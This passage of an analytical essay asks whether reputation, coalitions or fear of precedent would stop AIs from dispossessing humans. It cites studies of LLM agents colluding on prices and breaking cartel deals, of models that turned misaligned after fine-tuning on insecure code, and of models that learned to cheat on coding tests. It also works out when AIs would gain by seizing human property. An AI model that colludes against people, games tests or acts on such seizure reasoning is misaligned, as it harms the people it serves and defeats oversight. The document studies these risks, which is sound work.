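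A coalition of AIs could protect human property if its members care enough about the humans' security. Suppose three of the six AIs would stop trading with anyone who took the property. The other three would gain 20 each by taking it but lose 60 each in trade, so they would leave it alone. Carrying out the threat would lose each defender 60, rather than the 100 a lone defender would lose, because the three could still trade with each other. But an AI that cares only a little could change sides. If it values the humans' security at 5, a share of the property worth 10 is enough to persuade it.

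Ruthenis's argument assumes that none of the AIs cares about humans at all, so the commenter rejects the assumption more than the reasoning. They disagree mostly about how badly alignment will fail. If it fails completely in every AI, there will be no AIs to form a coalition in defense of humans.

### Programs that learn to keep prices high

The closest thing to experimental evidence comes from economics. Sellers who all keep their prices high share a larger profit at their customers' expense, but each is tempted to undercut the others. In tacit collusion, sellers resist this temptation without an agreement, usually because they expect rivals to respond to a price cut with cuts of their own.

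In 2020 Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello showed that simple pricing programs can learn to collude. They had two competing sellers use Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a running estimate of how profitable each price will be in the long run, given recent prices. The program usually picks the price with the best estimate and sometimes tries another at random. Without being told to cooperate, the programs settled on prices above the competitive level, punished price cuts and then went back to the high price, as *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review of this early work, calls it surprising that collusion still happened with four firms.

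The programs needed about a million rounds to learn this, which would take 114 years in a market where prices change every hour. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) finds that more advanced algorithms can learn it much faster, though only in some runs. What the programs learned is also in doubt. Another review, *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), reports that Q-learning programs that experiment enough don't collude, and that in one study collusion broke down when programs moved from training to a market. *Institutional AI* (2026) notes that some apparent collusion may be a result of poor exploration. A program that has rarely tried a low price may not have learned that it would be profitable.

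*Who Leads and Who Collects* cites a study of German petrol stations that suggests the effect also occurs in real markets. In places with two competing stations, margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

Language models can collude without a long period of training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each copy saw past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote itself notes for the next round. The copies couldn't communicate and weren't told that their competitor was an AI. Both were instructed to maximise long-run profit. In 21 runs, the instructions stressed profit again, and in another 21 they mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. Prices ended up above the competitive level in both sets of runs, and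 when the instructions stressed profit again, the two firms together earned close to what a monopolist would have.

Fish and colleagues also looked for the reason. Of the 239 sentences in the models' plans that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether these plans affected prices, the researchers went back to earlier points in the runs, replaced a model's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war and let it choose again. Prices rose by about 5 per cent of a monopolist's markup. When they inserted a plan to undercut the competitor, prices fell by about the same amount. The main findings held when they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026. The researchers acknowledge that their market was much simpler than a real one.

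Differences between sellers can weaken collusion, as Drexler's argument would suggest. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, ran a similar game with the open model DeepSeek-R1. Two patient agents raised prices to 22 per cent above the competitive level. Pairing a patient agent with a short-sighted one cut this markup to 10 per cent, and giving one agent less information about its rival's past prices cut it to 7 per cent. A language model and a Q-learning program did not reach lasting collusion. But a large model and a smaller one colluded about as well as two equals, with the larger one leading. AIs of unequal strength might therefore cooperate easily.

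Adding sellers had a less regular effect. Three agents raised prices by 36 per cent, four by 11 per cent and five by 3 per cent. This decline may not hold generally. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) found prices 12 to 32 per cent above the competitive level with five firms run by GPT-4, though those firms chose how much to produce instead of what to charge, and four of them together had 95 per cent of the market.

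Prices can be high without collusion. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) tested whether agents punished rivals and whether the agents' bids fell when they became short-sighted. It found signs of collusion in two cases, but even short-sighted agents kept bidding high in those cases because the power network protected them from competition. In another case, prices were high without any sign of collusion.

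Other experiments come closer to dividing up property. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language-model agents acting as firms that could sell several products split the market between them. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), rewriting agents' instructions to increase profit made them collude more steadily, including in markets they had not seen before.

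When models can message each other, some openly propose a cartel. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, sellers that could exchange messages suggested minimum prices to each other and asked for agreement. Andon Labs, an AI testing company, has models run simulated vending machines. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel in this test and raised the price of bottled water to $3. In the company's other business simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*.

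AI systems don't always keep the agreements they make with each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a later test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could email each other under pseudonyms. Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. According to Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, the models were paying $1.50 a bottle and agreed to charge at least $2.15, but Sol then charged $2.14.

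### From prices to property

These experiments support part of the case that AIs might collude. Programs with no loyalty to one another found arrangements that hurt outsiders, often without communicating. Reputation protects humans only if AIs are rewarded for treating them well, but in these games, rivals punish a seller that treats customers better by cutting its price. If AIs came to see generosity toward humans in the same way, an AI that spared its people could lose the other AIs' goodwill.

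But the games mostly leave out what is supposed to protect humans. In most of them the sellers don't buy anything from each other, so they can't refuse to trade with a seller that mistreats customers. None of the experiments includes a seller whose goals include protecting customers. The models also had instructions to make money, and a model that would charge $3 for water might still refuse to take people's homes. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini was sensitive to explicit instructions to avoid collusion, so instructions or training can make a difference.

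Customers also have more power than the ten million people in the example, because they can refuse to buy. Above a certain price, a cartel loses more from missed sales than it gains from charging more for the bottles it still sells, so it has its own reason to stop raising the price. No such limit applies to what AIs can take from people who can't leave or resist.

The games may make collusion look more fragile than it would be in our case, because a price cartel has to hold every day, while the six AIs need to act together only once. Cheating on a cartel also helps customers, since the cheater charges less. When GPT-5.6 Sol broke its promise, everyone who bought a bottle from it saved a cent. But an AI that cheated on an agreement to seize human property would take more than its share from the other AIs, and the humans would get nothing back.

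## Fear of being next as a reason not to dispossess humans

Suppose an AI has holdings worth 200 and could gain 10 by joining five others in seizing everything humans own. If the seizure would add more than 5 percentage points to the chance that the others later do the same to it, its expected loss is more than 10, so it does better to leave humans alone. Unlike the threat of lost trade, this precedent route can still work when all six AIs would act together, because each has to wonder what the other five will want once humans have nothing left to take.

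### From retirees to property rights

In *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson (2009) based his hope of a comfortable human retirement on robots sharing our law, whatever else they value. He argued that we want immigrants who are capable and won't rob us, and that we don't choose them by surveying their values. But he did not explain why robots would keep sharing that law with us once we had nothing to offer.

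In a later passage, which *Futurist Cinema* reproduces, Hanson gives a reason involving ems, which are human minds copied into computers. Workers today don't kill retirees and take their savings, partly because they have social ties to them and partly because doing so would threaten the legal and financial system that everyone relies on. Workers also expect to retire. Hanson grants that ems would not expect to become human, but says retired ems would be vulnerable in similar ways.

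Guive Assadi asks why the rest of America doesn't take everything in Alaska, which he values at about a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. Assadi thinks they hold back partly because they care about Alaskans, but mostly because owners elsewhere would fear for their own property. People who expect to lose what they build stop working and investing, so even those whose property was safe would find less to buy.

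For the same fear to protect humans, AIs must need their property to be secure from one another, and taking human property must make AI property less secure. The first condition seems likely to hold if there are many AIs with different goals, since each has to know which data centres it can count on keeping. To meet the second, Assadi wants AIs to earn wages and own land and shares under the same laws as people, starting while they still have to work with people.

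Some AIs must also see themselves as possible victims. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a conversation with Filan, Assadi imagines a future with weak A AIs, stronger B AIs and very strong C AIs. If the B and C AIs took everything humans own, the A AIs would know that they were now the weakest owners left.

This argument does not depend on human labour. Salib and Goldstein (2026) also want AIs to have basic private-law rights, but they expect peace to come from many small trades between humans and AIs, and Assadi reads them as assuming that AIs will still want human labour. The ten million people in the earlier example have no labour that their AI wants, so only Assadi's version could help them. *Against Coercion* (2026) adds that AIs with secure legal ownership of their weights and computers would share an interest in stopping any AI that tried to take over, and could match its speed.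 That would help against a single rebel, but here all the AIs might take part in dispossessing humans.

Assadi's main evidence that seizures ruin economies is War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921. He says industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent, though he acknowledges that the First World War and the civil war also did great damage. A bigger problem with the example is that the Bolsheviks took farms and factories from the people who ran them. AIs that took land from idle owners would lose no workers, so any harm to the economy would have to come from frightening other AIs.

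### How much fear is enough

An AI deciding whether to join a seizure should count only the danger that the seizure adds. Suppose it has assets worth 200 and already faces a 20 per cent chance of losing them all to a stronger rival, whatever happens to humans. If joining raises that chance to 22 per cent, its expected loss rises by 4. Its expected gain from joining is 10, so it joins.

The fear is also weaker when the possible loss is far off. An AI that expects to stay strong for decades might give a loss that distant a fifth of the weight of the same loss today. Its holdings of 200 would then count as only 40, so dispossessing humans would have to raise its own risk of dispossession by more than 25 percentage points to deter it.

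The AIs with the most to fear from a seizure of human property may also be the least able to prevent it. Suppose a C AI owns 400 and thinks the seizure would raise its own risk of being dispossessed by 1 percentage point. It expects to lose 4 and wants to go ahead. An A AI that owns 50 and thinks its risk would rise by 30 points expects to lose 15, so it objects. Humans are safe only if the C AIs have to take that objection into account.

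Assadi thinks they might, because the weaker AIs could go on strike. Filan supposed that the best AIs did 60 per cent of the work, the weaker ones 40 per cent and humans none. Even a partial strike could make the seizure a bad deal. If a C AI pays weaker AIs 50 a year, and they want 5 per cent more because their savings are no longer safe, then after four years the extra 2.5 a year has used up a gain of 10 from the seizure.

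Filan replied that the strong AIs could also seize the weaker ones' computers and run copies of themselves on them, which no conqueror of Alaska could do with land. Assadi answered that computers are easier to wreck than land, so the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy their own. He also expects the economy to keep needing small, cheap models for simple jobs, in which case the strong AIs would have to build more of the AIs they had dispossessed. This second answer is better because it doesn't depend on how well the strong AIs guard what they seize. But the C AIs could also win over the weaker ones by offering them a share, since an A AI that expects to lose 15 would accept a share of 16.

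### Where the taking could stop

The A AIs have little to fear if everyone can see who will be robbed and who won't. Filan suggested that the AIs might rob only those who produce nothing, so an A AI that still did some useful work would be safe. Assadi answered that it wouldn't be safe for long, because the A AIs will one day be obsolete too and will still own whatever they saved while they worked. They will then be in the position humans are in now, and the rule they helped to make will apply to them.

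This answer requires AI progress to continue after humans drop out of the economy, and it requires old AIs to fall behind. Filan thought progress might eventually run out. Assadi replied that fashions would still change, so AIs that excelled at making one kind of children's bracelet might have no work when another kind became popular. He also asked why, if AIs can avoid obsolescence through upgrades, humans can't do the same. Filan expects AIs to be easier to upgrade because their designers can plan for upgrades, while nobody designed the human brain to be upgraded.

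Assadi is right that if every AI expects to be obsolete one day, a rule that dispossesses "those who produce nothing" is a bad one for AIs. A rule that dispossesses only "humans" is much safer for them, because an obsolete AI is still an AI. Suppose an A AI with holdings of 200 thinks it has an even chance of becoming obsolete. Under the first rule, its expected loss is 100. Under the second, its only risk is that AIs that have robbed humans will later rob AIs too. If it thinks this adds 3 percentage points to its chance of being dispossessed, its expected loss is 6, against a gain of 10 from dispossessing humans.

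Assadi doubts that AIs would settle on property rights for AIs alone. He argues that most natural divisions between groups never lead to war, and he expects humans and AIs to work together in mixed organisations long before humans become obsolete. He thinks the division would become dangerous mainly if people kept AIs without rights, as slaveholders once made the line between slave and free the one that mattered in a revolt. These are good reasons to doubt that AIs will hate humans as a group. But AIs that wanted the land wouldn't need to hate humans to take it, only to describe the victims in a way that excluded themselves.

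Blurring that description would help humans. Filan would count a digital copy of a human mind as human, and such a copy might run on the same machines as an AI and own shares in the same companies. An AI might then worry about how carefully the others would distinguish human shareholders from AI ones. But a rule that applies to everybody can still harm mostly humans. A heavy tax on farmland would take the homes of ten million people who need room to live and grow food, while an AI in a compact data centre would barely be affected.

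AIs might also decide whose property to respect based on some skill in dealing with one another that humans can't learn. We don't trade with ants, for instance, because they can't understand an offer. Assadi replies that a man selling ice cream on a beach couldn't follow Amazon's contracts or software either, yet Amazon doesn't take his cart, because both understand the simple rules of property and that is enough. But the police also protect the seller, which may be why Amazon leaves his cart alone. Assadi also argues that if AIs do develop a skill humans can't learn, the present generation of AIs has to worry that a later one will develop a skill it can't learn either.

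Filan's most awkward objection was that, on Assadi's reasoning, we should spare pigs to set a good example, since people are stronger than pigs and may soon be weaker than AIs. Assadi answered that pigs don't themselves keep to any rule against killing, and that most people have never thought about how AIs might treat them, whereas AIs will know that stronger AIs are coming. Filan replied that the pigs' behaviour shouldn't matter, since fear for ourselves is supposed to restrain us. He also has the impression that most people who work on AI risk still eat meat, even though they have thought about stronger successors more than almost anyone. Assadi said he would consider becoming a vegetarian again.

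### Whose removal unsettles the rest

In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin worked out when members of a group should be afraid to expel one of their own. In their model, each member has a fixed amount of power and nobody can make a binding promise. Members who together hold more than half of the power can expel the others and divide everything in proportion to their own power. The survivors can then do the same to each other. A coalition is self-enforcing if no part of it could expel the rest and then hold together itself.

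Suppose three AIs have powers of 3, 4 and 5. Any two of them hold more than half of the total of 12, so they could expel the third. But if the AIs with 3 and 4 expelled the one with 5, the AI with 4 would hold more than half of the remaining 7 and could expel its partner. The same is true of every other pair. The weaker partner can foresee this and refuses to join, so all three keep their property, even if they don't like each other or obey any law.

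If humans with a power of 0.1 join the three AIs, the AIs hold 12 of the total 12.1 and can expel them. The AIs are then back in their stable group of three, each no less safe than before. The weakest AI was protected because the others would have turned on each other without it, but the AIs have no such reason to keep the humans.

This would change if humans had slightly more power. With a power of 2, they could join the AIs with 3 and 4 to expel the AI with 5, forming a group that holds 9 of the total 14. No member would have more than half of the 9, so the group would be stable. Both AIs would prefer it to a group of three AIs because humans would take a smaller share than the AI with 5. Humans need a power of just over 1 for this, about a third of the weakest AI's. With less, the AI with 4 could expel both its partners.

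Acemoglu and colleagues show that when members are almost equal in power, only coalitions of certain sizes, such as 3, 7 and 15, are self-enforcing. Seven AIs of almost equal power would leave one another alone, because if they expelled one, the strongest three of the remaining six could expel the other three. But they could safely expel an eighth party with almost no power.

Assadi relies on uncertainty about where the expulsions will end, which the model leaves out. Its members can calculate the end point exactly, so they learn nothing from watching an expulsion. Real AIs would be less certain. For example, the AI with 5 might grow to 8, and then it could expel both of the others. But it could do that whether or not they had already expelled the humans, so this danger alone gives them no reason to keep the humans.

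Precedent helps the powerless only if robbing them changes how AIs expect to treat each other. Assadi thinks it would, because he sees secure property as a focal point, an arrangement that people keep to because they expect others to. If AIs all rely on the rule that nobody takes anyone's property, breaking it once could make every owner nervous. But they could rob humans without breaking a narrower rule that no AI takes another AI's property. Giving AIs property under human law makes the broader rule more likely at the start, but AIs could move to the narrower one later.

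### The Cherokees and the Tasmanians

Assadi uses history to argue that taking everything from a weaker group is rarer and less profitable than people suppose. By his account, the British left some Indian royal houses their lands, and the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobility. He also says the Mongols planned to kill the Chinese and turn their country into pasture, but dropped the plan when an adviser, Yelü Chucai, suggested taxing them instead. In these cases, though, the conquered had something to offer. The Aztec royals made Mexico easier to govern and the Chinese could pay taxes, but the ten million people in the example can do neither for their AI.

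The removal of the Cherokees is a better test. Assadi considers it a mistake even from a selfish standpoint. He contrasts it with Thomas Jefferson's earlier policy, under which tribes would take up modern farming, need perhaps a tenth of their land, and give up the rest in a partly forced sale. He says the policy was working with the Cherokees until white settlers invaded their land and Andrew Jackson abandoned the government's treaties. Assadi says he is no expert on the period.

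Even if he is right about the mistake, the Cherokees' experience counts against his proposal. They used American courts, and in *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832) the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in their territory. The government removed them anyway. White landowners had little reason to think they would be next, because they could see that race determined whose land was taken. Other tribes did have reason to fear. Their distrust may have made later wars more expensive, but it didn't save the Cherokees' land or, in the end, most of the other tribes' land.

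Jefferson's plan also suggests that fear of being next may not stop AIs from dispossessing humans if they compensate them. Assadi thinks the plan made economic sense, though he doesn't call it just. An AI that moved ten million people onto a tenth of their land and paid them something for the rest might not frighten other AIs much, especially if they could expect similar compensation when their own turn came.

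Assadi calls Tasmania the most plausible case in which total dispossession benefited the dispossessors. Rising seas had cut the Tasmanians off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and he says they had lost much of their technology by the time Europeans arrived. After a brief war, colonists sent most of the survivors to a small island, where many died, though the Tasmanians have descendants today. He says AIs might treat us better because our situation differs in two ways from that of the Tasmanians, who faced an enormous gap in ability from the start and had never shared a system of property with the colonists. He adds that the Tasmanians had no authorities the colonists could negotiate with.

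Some of the exiles gave a different account when they petitioned Queen Victoria in 1846. They said they had given up their country under an agreement with the governor and had kept their side of it. If they were right, the colonists could negotiate with them well enough but had little reason to honour the agreement afterwards.

Another lesson Filan drew from the Cherokees is that property rights are hard to restore once someone has broken them. He supposed that each AI had a 0.5 per cent chance of taking some human property against its own interest. If the AIs choose independently, the chance that at least one does so is about 10 per cent with 20 AIs and 39 per cent with 100. Once one has done it, the rule is weaker and the others have less reason to protect it. Having more AIs makes it harder for all of them to agree on a theft, but more likely that one of them will start.

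Time has a similar effect. Econlib (2016) published an objection to Hanson's hopes for ems, which would think so fast that they lived through years in a single day. The objection is that a small risk of conflict in each em generation would add up to a large risk in each human generation. If ems went through a thousand generations in one human generation, with a 0.1 per cent risk each time, the chance of conflict would be 63 per cent. In a passage that Econlib quotes, Hanson also relied on social ties between ems and humans, but his critic expected ems to develop a separate identity within a few of their own generations. That would draw a clearer line between ems and humans, so ems could more easily dispossess humans without going on to dispossess each other.

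Assadi agreed that a chain reaction was possible, but thought AIs might police one another to prevent it, as the United States should have policed the settlers. He puts the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement at 5 to 10 per cent if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. Much of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that one AI, or a tightly coordinated group, quickly outgrows everyone else. His estimate doesn't cover smaller losses, and he expects some people will still lose their property in future wars and revolutions.

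## Observers who do not respond to how humans are treated

Reputation-based protection can fail even if no AI dominates, the AIs have made no agreement, and news travels freely. If all five of the actor's trading partners learn that it has cleared ten million people off their land but keep trading with it as before, the actor saves 10 and loses nothing. The drop in observers' willingness to deal, which is *d* in the condition for restraint, is zero.

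These observers may have very different reasons for doing nothing. They may not value humans, or they may learn nothing about the actor from what it did. They may disapprove but want someone else to take on the burden of penalising it. They may have thought less of the actor while it was kind, because they took its kindness for weakness. Each reason affects the three routes differently.

| Why the observer does nothing | Evidence route | Norm route | Precedent route |
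|---|---|---|---|
| It does not value humans or follow a rule that protects them | Open | Closed | Open |
| It learns nothing from how the actor treats humans | Closed | Open | Open |
| It would rather leave the penalty to others | Mostly open | Weak | Weak |
| It reads kindness as weakness | Works against humans | Open | Open |

Humans get no protection from an observer only if every route fails at once.

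### What an observer can learn

A rational observer uses Bayes' rule to work out how far to change its mind. Suppose the chip maker thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the actor is trustworthy, meaning that the actor would deal fairly even if it could get away with cheating. The chip maker also believes that trustworthy AIs treat humans well 90 per cent of the time and other AIs 30 per cent of the time.

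Out of 100 AIs like the actor, 60 are trustworthy, and 54 of those treat humans well. Of the other 40, 12 treat humans well. In total, 66 treat humans well, so good treatment raises the chip maker's trust to 54 ÷ 66, or about 0.82. Of the 34 that treat humans badly, 6 are trustworthy, so bad treatment lowers trust to about 0.18.

If trustworthy and untrustworthy AIs both treat humans well 90 per cent of the time, the chip maker can't use that treatment to tell them apart. Six in ten AIs are trustworthy whether they are seen treating humans well or badly, so the chip maker's trust stays at 0.6 in either case.

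The link doesn't have to be strong to protect humans. If an observer's willingness to deal equals its trust, *d* in the original case is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64, and the actor's expected loss across the five observers is 5 × 0.8 × 0.64 × 20, or about 51. If untrustworthy AIs treat humans well 80 per cent of the time instead of 30, *d* falls to 0.2 and the loss to 16, which is still more than the 10 the actor would save. At 85 per cent, the loss is about 9, which is too small to deter the actor.

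The effect also depends on what the observers already know. After years of honest trade, the five might be 99 per cent sure that the actor is trustworthy. With the original figures of 90 and 30 per cent, bad treatment of humans then lowers their trust only to about 93 per cent, and the actor expects to lose about 5. The evidence route therefore works best between AIs that don't know each other well. But small groups of AIs that deal with each other constantly are the ones best able to keep track of who did what.

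### The farmer and his hen

In the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares compare an AI that takes from humans to a farmer who takes his hen's eggs without anyone thinking him a thief. They add that people never respected the property rights of dodos, and until fairly recently often didn't respect those of people from other cultures either.

Honest and dishonest farmers take eggs from their hens equally often, because nearly every farmer does, so by Bayes' rule a neighbour who sees a farmer take eggs learns nothing about his honesty. The example shows that an AI could be honest with its peers and still rob humans, but not that AIs will be like this. If half the farmers in a village instead refused to take eggs on principle, and those farmers also tended to repay their debts, a lender would want to know whether a borrower took eggs.

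The farmer's motive also matters. His neighbours understand that he takes the eggs because he wants breakfast, but they might not leave their children with him if he broke the hen's legs for fun. An AI that clears people off farmland to build data centres is much more like the farmer who wants breakfast. The evidence route may be strongest against pointless cruelty, which a selfish AI has little reason to commit.

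The example of a carer who empties the bank account of a patient with dementia better supports the idea that reputation would protect humans. The patient can't retaliate and may not notice, yet people would call the carer a thief and refuse to hire him again. Unlike the hen, the patient owned the money under the same rules as everyone else, and the carer had accepted a duty. An AI that had worked for people under human law and promised to look after them would be in a similar position. If it broke that promise, observers would have evidence about whether it keeps its promises, unless they already expected it to keep its word only to those who can check, like a used-car salesman who is honest only with mechanics.

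### What people infer from cruelty to animals

People draw conclusions about someone's character from how he treats animals. In *Moral signals, public outrage, and immaterial harms*, Tannenbaum, Uhlmann and Diermeier (2011) asked 68 students about two men who had each learned that his girlfriend was unfaithful. One beat up his girlfriend, and the other beat up his girlfriend's cat. The students thought beating the cat was less wrong but that the man who did it had the worse character.

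The result held up when 273 adults each read about only one of the men and judged either his act or his character. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated beating the woman 80 for wrongness and beating the cat 73. They rated the man who beat the woman 51 for bad character and the man who beat the cat 61. The students had thought beating a cat was rarer, but its rarity didn't explain their judgments.

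In another experiment, people chose between two candidates for chief executive. One wanted a salary of $2 million, and the other wanted $1 million and a signing bonus worth $40,000. People preferred the cheaper candidate when the bonus was cash, but the more expensive one when it was a marble table. That preference was stronger when the table had the cheaper candidate's portrait carved into it. People will therefore give up a lot over something that does little harm if they think it reveals the other side's character.

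This is good evidence that an observer can respond strongly to an act without caring much about its victim. But participants mostly answered questions about the sadism and empathy of the man who beat the cat, and weren't asked whether he would repay a loan. They were also mostly Western, and Tannenbaum and colleagues leave open why cruelty to animals seems so revealing.

The inference may well be correct for people. Tannenbaum and colleagues cite research in which animal abuse strongly predicts other antisocial and illegal behaviour. People prejudiced against one social group also tend to be prejudiced against others, which Jaeger calls generalized prejudice in *Prejudice Across Species Lines*. According to Faunalytics' *Devaluation Of Animals Is Linked To Devaluation Of Humans*, European survey data from 2008 and 2012 extend this pattern to animals but don't show its cause.

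This is likely because the same empathy restrains people in both cases. But an AI that pays its suppliers only because it wants more chips doesn't rely on empathy, so the suppliers learn nothing new from its lack of empathy for humans.

### Bad conduct that spreads in language models

Betley and colleagues found that training a language model to behave badly in one way can make it behave badly in others. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a narrow set of examples so that it would write insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then answered questions unrelated to programming by telling users to electrocute themselves, suggesting violence as a way to make quick cash, and arguing for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

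An AI's conduct in one area is useful to an observer if it predicts the AI's conduct in another. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) tested this kind of prediction in models trained to give unsafe medical advice. How often a model gave unsafe medical advice predicted how often it gave unsafe DIY advice. Once the researchers had worked out the relationship from some models, they could predict a new model's rate of unsafe DIY advice from its rate of unsafe medical advice alone. An AI deciding whether to trust another would want a similar relationship between how AIs treat humans and how they treat their trading partners.

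But the strength of the link varies widely between models. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 sets of bad examples and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour outside the subject of their training. They scored the change from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result). Ministral-3-14B averaged 0.565, Llama-3.3-70B 0.306 and Qwen3.8-27B 0.001. The two newest models changed least, though Qwen's score may be so low because the training method left much of the model untouched.

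Models that looked equally bad overall were also often bad in different ways. In 68 per cent of the pairs with identical scores on a standard test, the two models differed by more than 0.2 on at least one kind of behaviour. The largest difference was usually in deception. This weakens the evidence route, because deception is what a trading partner most wants to know about.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that emergent misalignment is more fragile than earlier work implied. A few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the researchers made the lengths similar, they could repeatedly make models misaligned.

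In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained models on coding problems that the models could pass by cheating. Models that learned to cheat also became misaligned in other ways. But when the training instructions presented cheating as acceptable, models still learned to cheat and otherwise behaved about as well as models that never had. For the same reason, we may learn nothing about a farmer's character from his taking a hen's eggs, since he can take them without becoming the kind of man who breaks rules. Another group of researchers found no measurable benefit from such instructions, so the result may depend on the model or the training.

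Jose and Stastny also tried to teach a model that cheating was acceptable before it learned to cheat, using documents that described cheating favourably. The model agreed with the documents when asked, but after it learned to cheat, it became even more misaligned than a model without this preparation. An AI that says taking from humans isn't theft might therefore still be more likely to steal from other AIs.

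Kindness toward one group can also extend to another. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a small model on documents that favoured animal welfare and never mentioned humans. It became more compassionate toward humans than a model trained on documents about urban density. However, the training made no significant difference on tests of power-seeking or corrigibility (roughly, willingness to accept human correction). If this holds more generally, observers may be able to infer from an AI's kindness to one weak group how it treats other weak groups, but not how it treats its rivals. The experiments used only one small model, and Brazilek and Tidmarsh did not correct for the many statistical comparisons they ran.

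### Whether the link holds for very different minds

According to the leading explanation of emergent misalignment, models learn to imitate many characters from human writing, and developers then train them to play a helpful assistant. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) explains that writing insecure code fits a malicious or subversive character better than a competent assistant, so training on such code pushes the model toward that character and the rest of its habits.

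Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origin of these characters. They identified patterns of activity inside four models that could make the models misaligned, then searched a million web documents for text that produced the same patterns. They found recurring stories about villains and domination. Training models on those documents didn't reliably make them misaligned, but training on question-and-answer examples that another model had written from the same material did.

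If this explanation is right, models link cruelty to treachery because human authors do. A villain who kicks a dog in the first chapter usually betrays his friends later. The link should still hold for an AI that learned from human writing and has kept the characters it learned. It is much less clear that it would hold for an AI that has rebuilt itself many times in pursuit of a single goal, or for one that grew out of an alien civilisation's writing, in which the hero might be the one who clears the weak off their land.

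An AI's persona can change with further training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a small amount of harmless training, even on unrelated subjects, can reverse emergent misalignment. An observer that learns of an old massacre would have to ask whether the AI responsible has been trained further since. That possibility weakens the evidence but doesn't make it worthless, because an AI that harmed humans and never changed would still be a bad risk.

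Models can also treat one group well and neglect another. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) suggests that the usual training for helpfulness may lead models to neglect animal welfare, and that safety tests don't detect this because they focus on harm to humans. AIs that had learned to treat one another fairly could neglect humans in the same way.

The evidence route can work even if the link isn't real, as long as observers believe in it. If the chip maker learned from human stories, it might distrust an AI that mistreated its humans even if such AIs always paid their bills. But it would then lose good customers to a rival that checked the payment records. An unfounded belief could protect humans for a while, but probably not for long in a competitive market.

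### Reputations that count only within a group

In 2012 Naoki Masuda modelled a population divided into groups, whose members judged outsiders by the reputation of their whole group. Depending on the norm, members came to cooperate either with everyone or only within their own group. When Masuda required them to judge encounters within and between groups by the same norm, only cooperation with everyone survived. But the outsiders in Masuda's model could return help, unlike the humans in our example.

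AIs would have a selfish reason to leave humans out of the norm. Suppose each AI gets three requests for help from other AIs and one from a human, and is helped three times. Helping takes 1 from the giver and is worth 4 to the receiver. If the norm covers humans, each AI helps four times and ends up with 12 − 4 = 8. If it covers only AIs, each helps three times and ends up with 12 − 3 = 9. Every AI is therefore better off when the norm excludes humans, even if none of them dislikes humans or plots against them.

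The way today's models judge people suggests they would at least start with a wider norm. Pires, Samson and colleagues (*How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, 2025) gave 21 models a set of 43,200 prompts in which one person either helped another or refused. All but one of the models generally judged it good to help someone with a good reputation and bad to refuse. If current models became the observers, an AI that mistreated well-regarded humans could expect some disapproval.

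Most models judged it good to help people with bad reputations, but they disagreed on whether refusing was bad, and newer versions were generally more willing to excuse a refusal. An actor could exploit this by persuading observers that its ten million people were criminals or cheats. Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging, which also condemns anyone who helps those in bad standing. If observers followed that norm and believed the slander, an AI that kept looking after the people would damage its own reputation.

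Pires and colleagues also asked some models to choose judgments that would maximise cooperation. The models moved toward image scoring, which ignores whom a player helps. That would benefit humans, since an actor could no longer excuse not helping them by damaging their reputation. But the scenarios involved only humans, and nobody knows how the models would judge an AI that refused to help a human.

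Models may also be biased in favour of AIs. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, had models choose between two descriptions of the same product, one by a person and one by GPT-4. The models chose GPT-4's description 89 per cent of the time, and human judges 36 per cent. The figures for scientific abstracts were 78 per cent for models and 61 for humans, and for film summaries 70 and 58. The comparison used only 13 human judges, and the models are now old.

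A preference for AI writing could affect whose story observers believe, even if they aren't indifferent to humans. The ten million people might send the chip maker a complaint in their own words, while the actor sends a polished report saying that the people are doing well. If the chip maker prefers AI prose, it may believe the report.

There is also some evidence of a norm that favours humans. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* that AI agents favoured their own group over other agents but stopped when the other group was human, although the bias could return if they doubted that the group was human. For now, some models seem to give humans special, favourable treatment, but perhaps not very reliably.

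### Leaving the penalty to others

Observers who care about humans may still do nothing, because they would lose something by penalising the actor. For example, suppose each of the five trading partners values the people's safety at 10 and would lose 5 by cutting off trade, and the actor would give the land back if any one of them did so. A lone observer would act, since 10 is more than 5. But with five observers, each would rather another did it.

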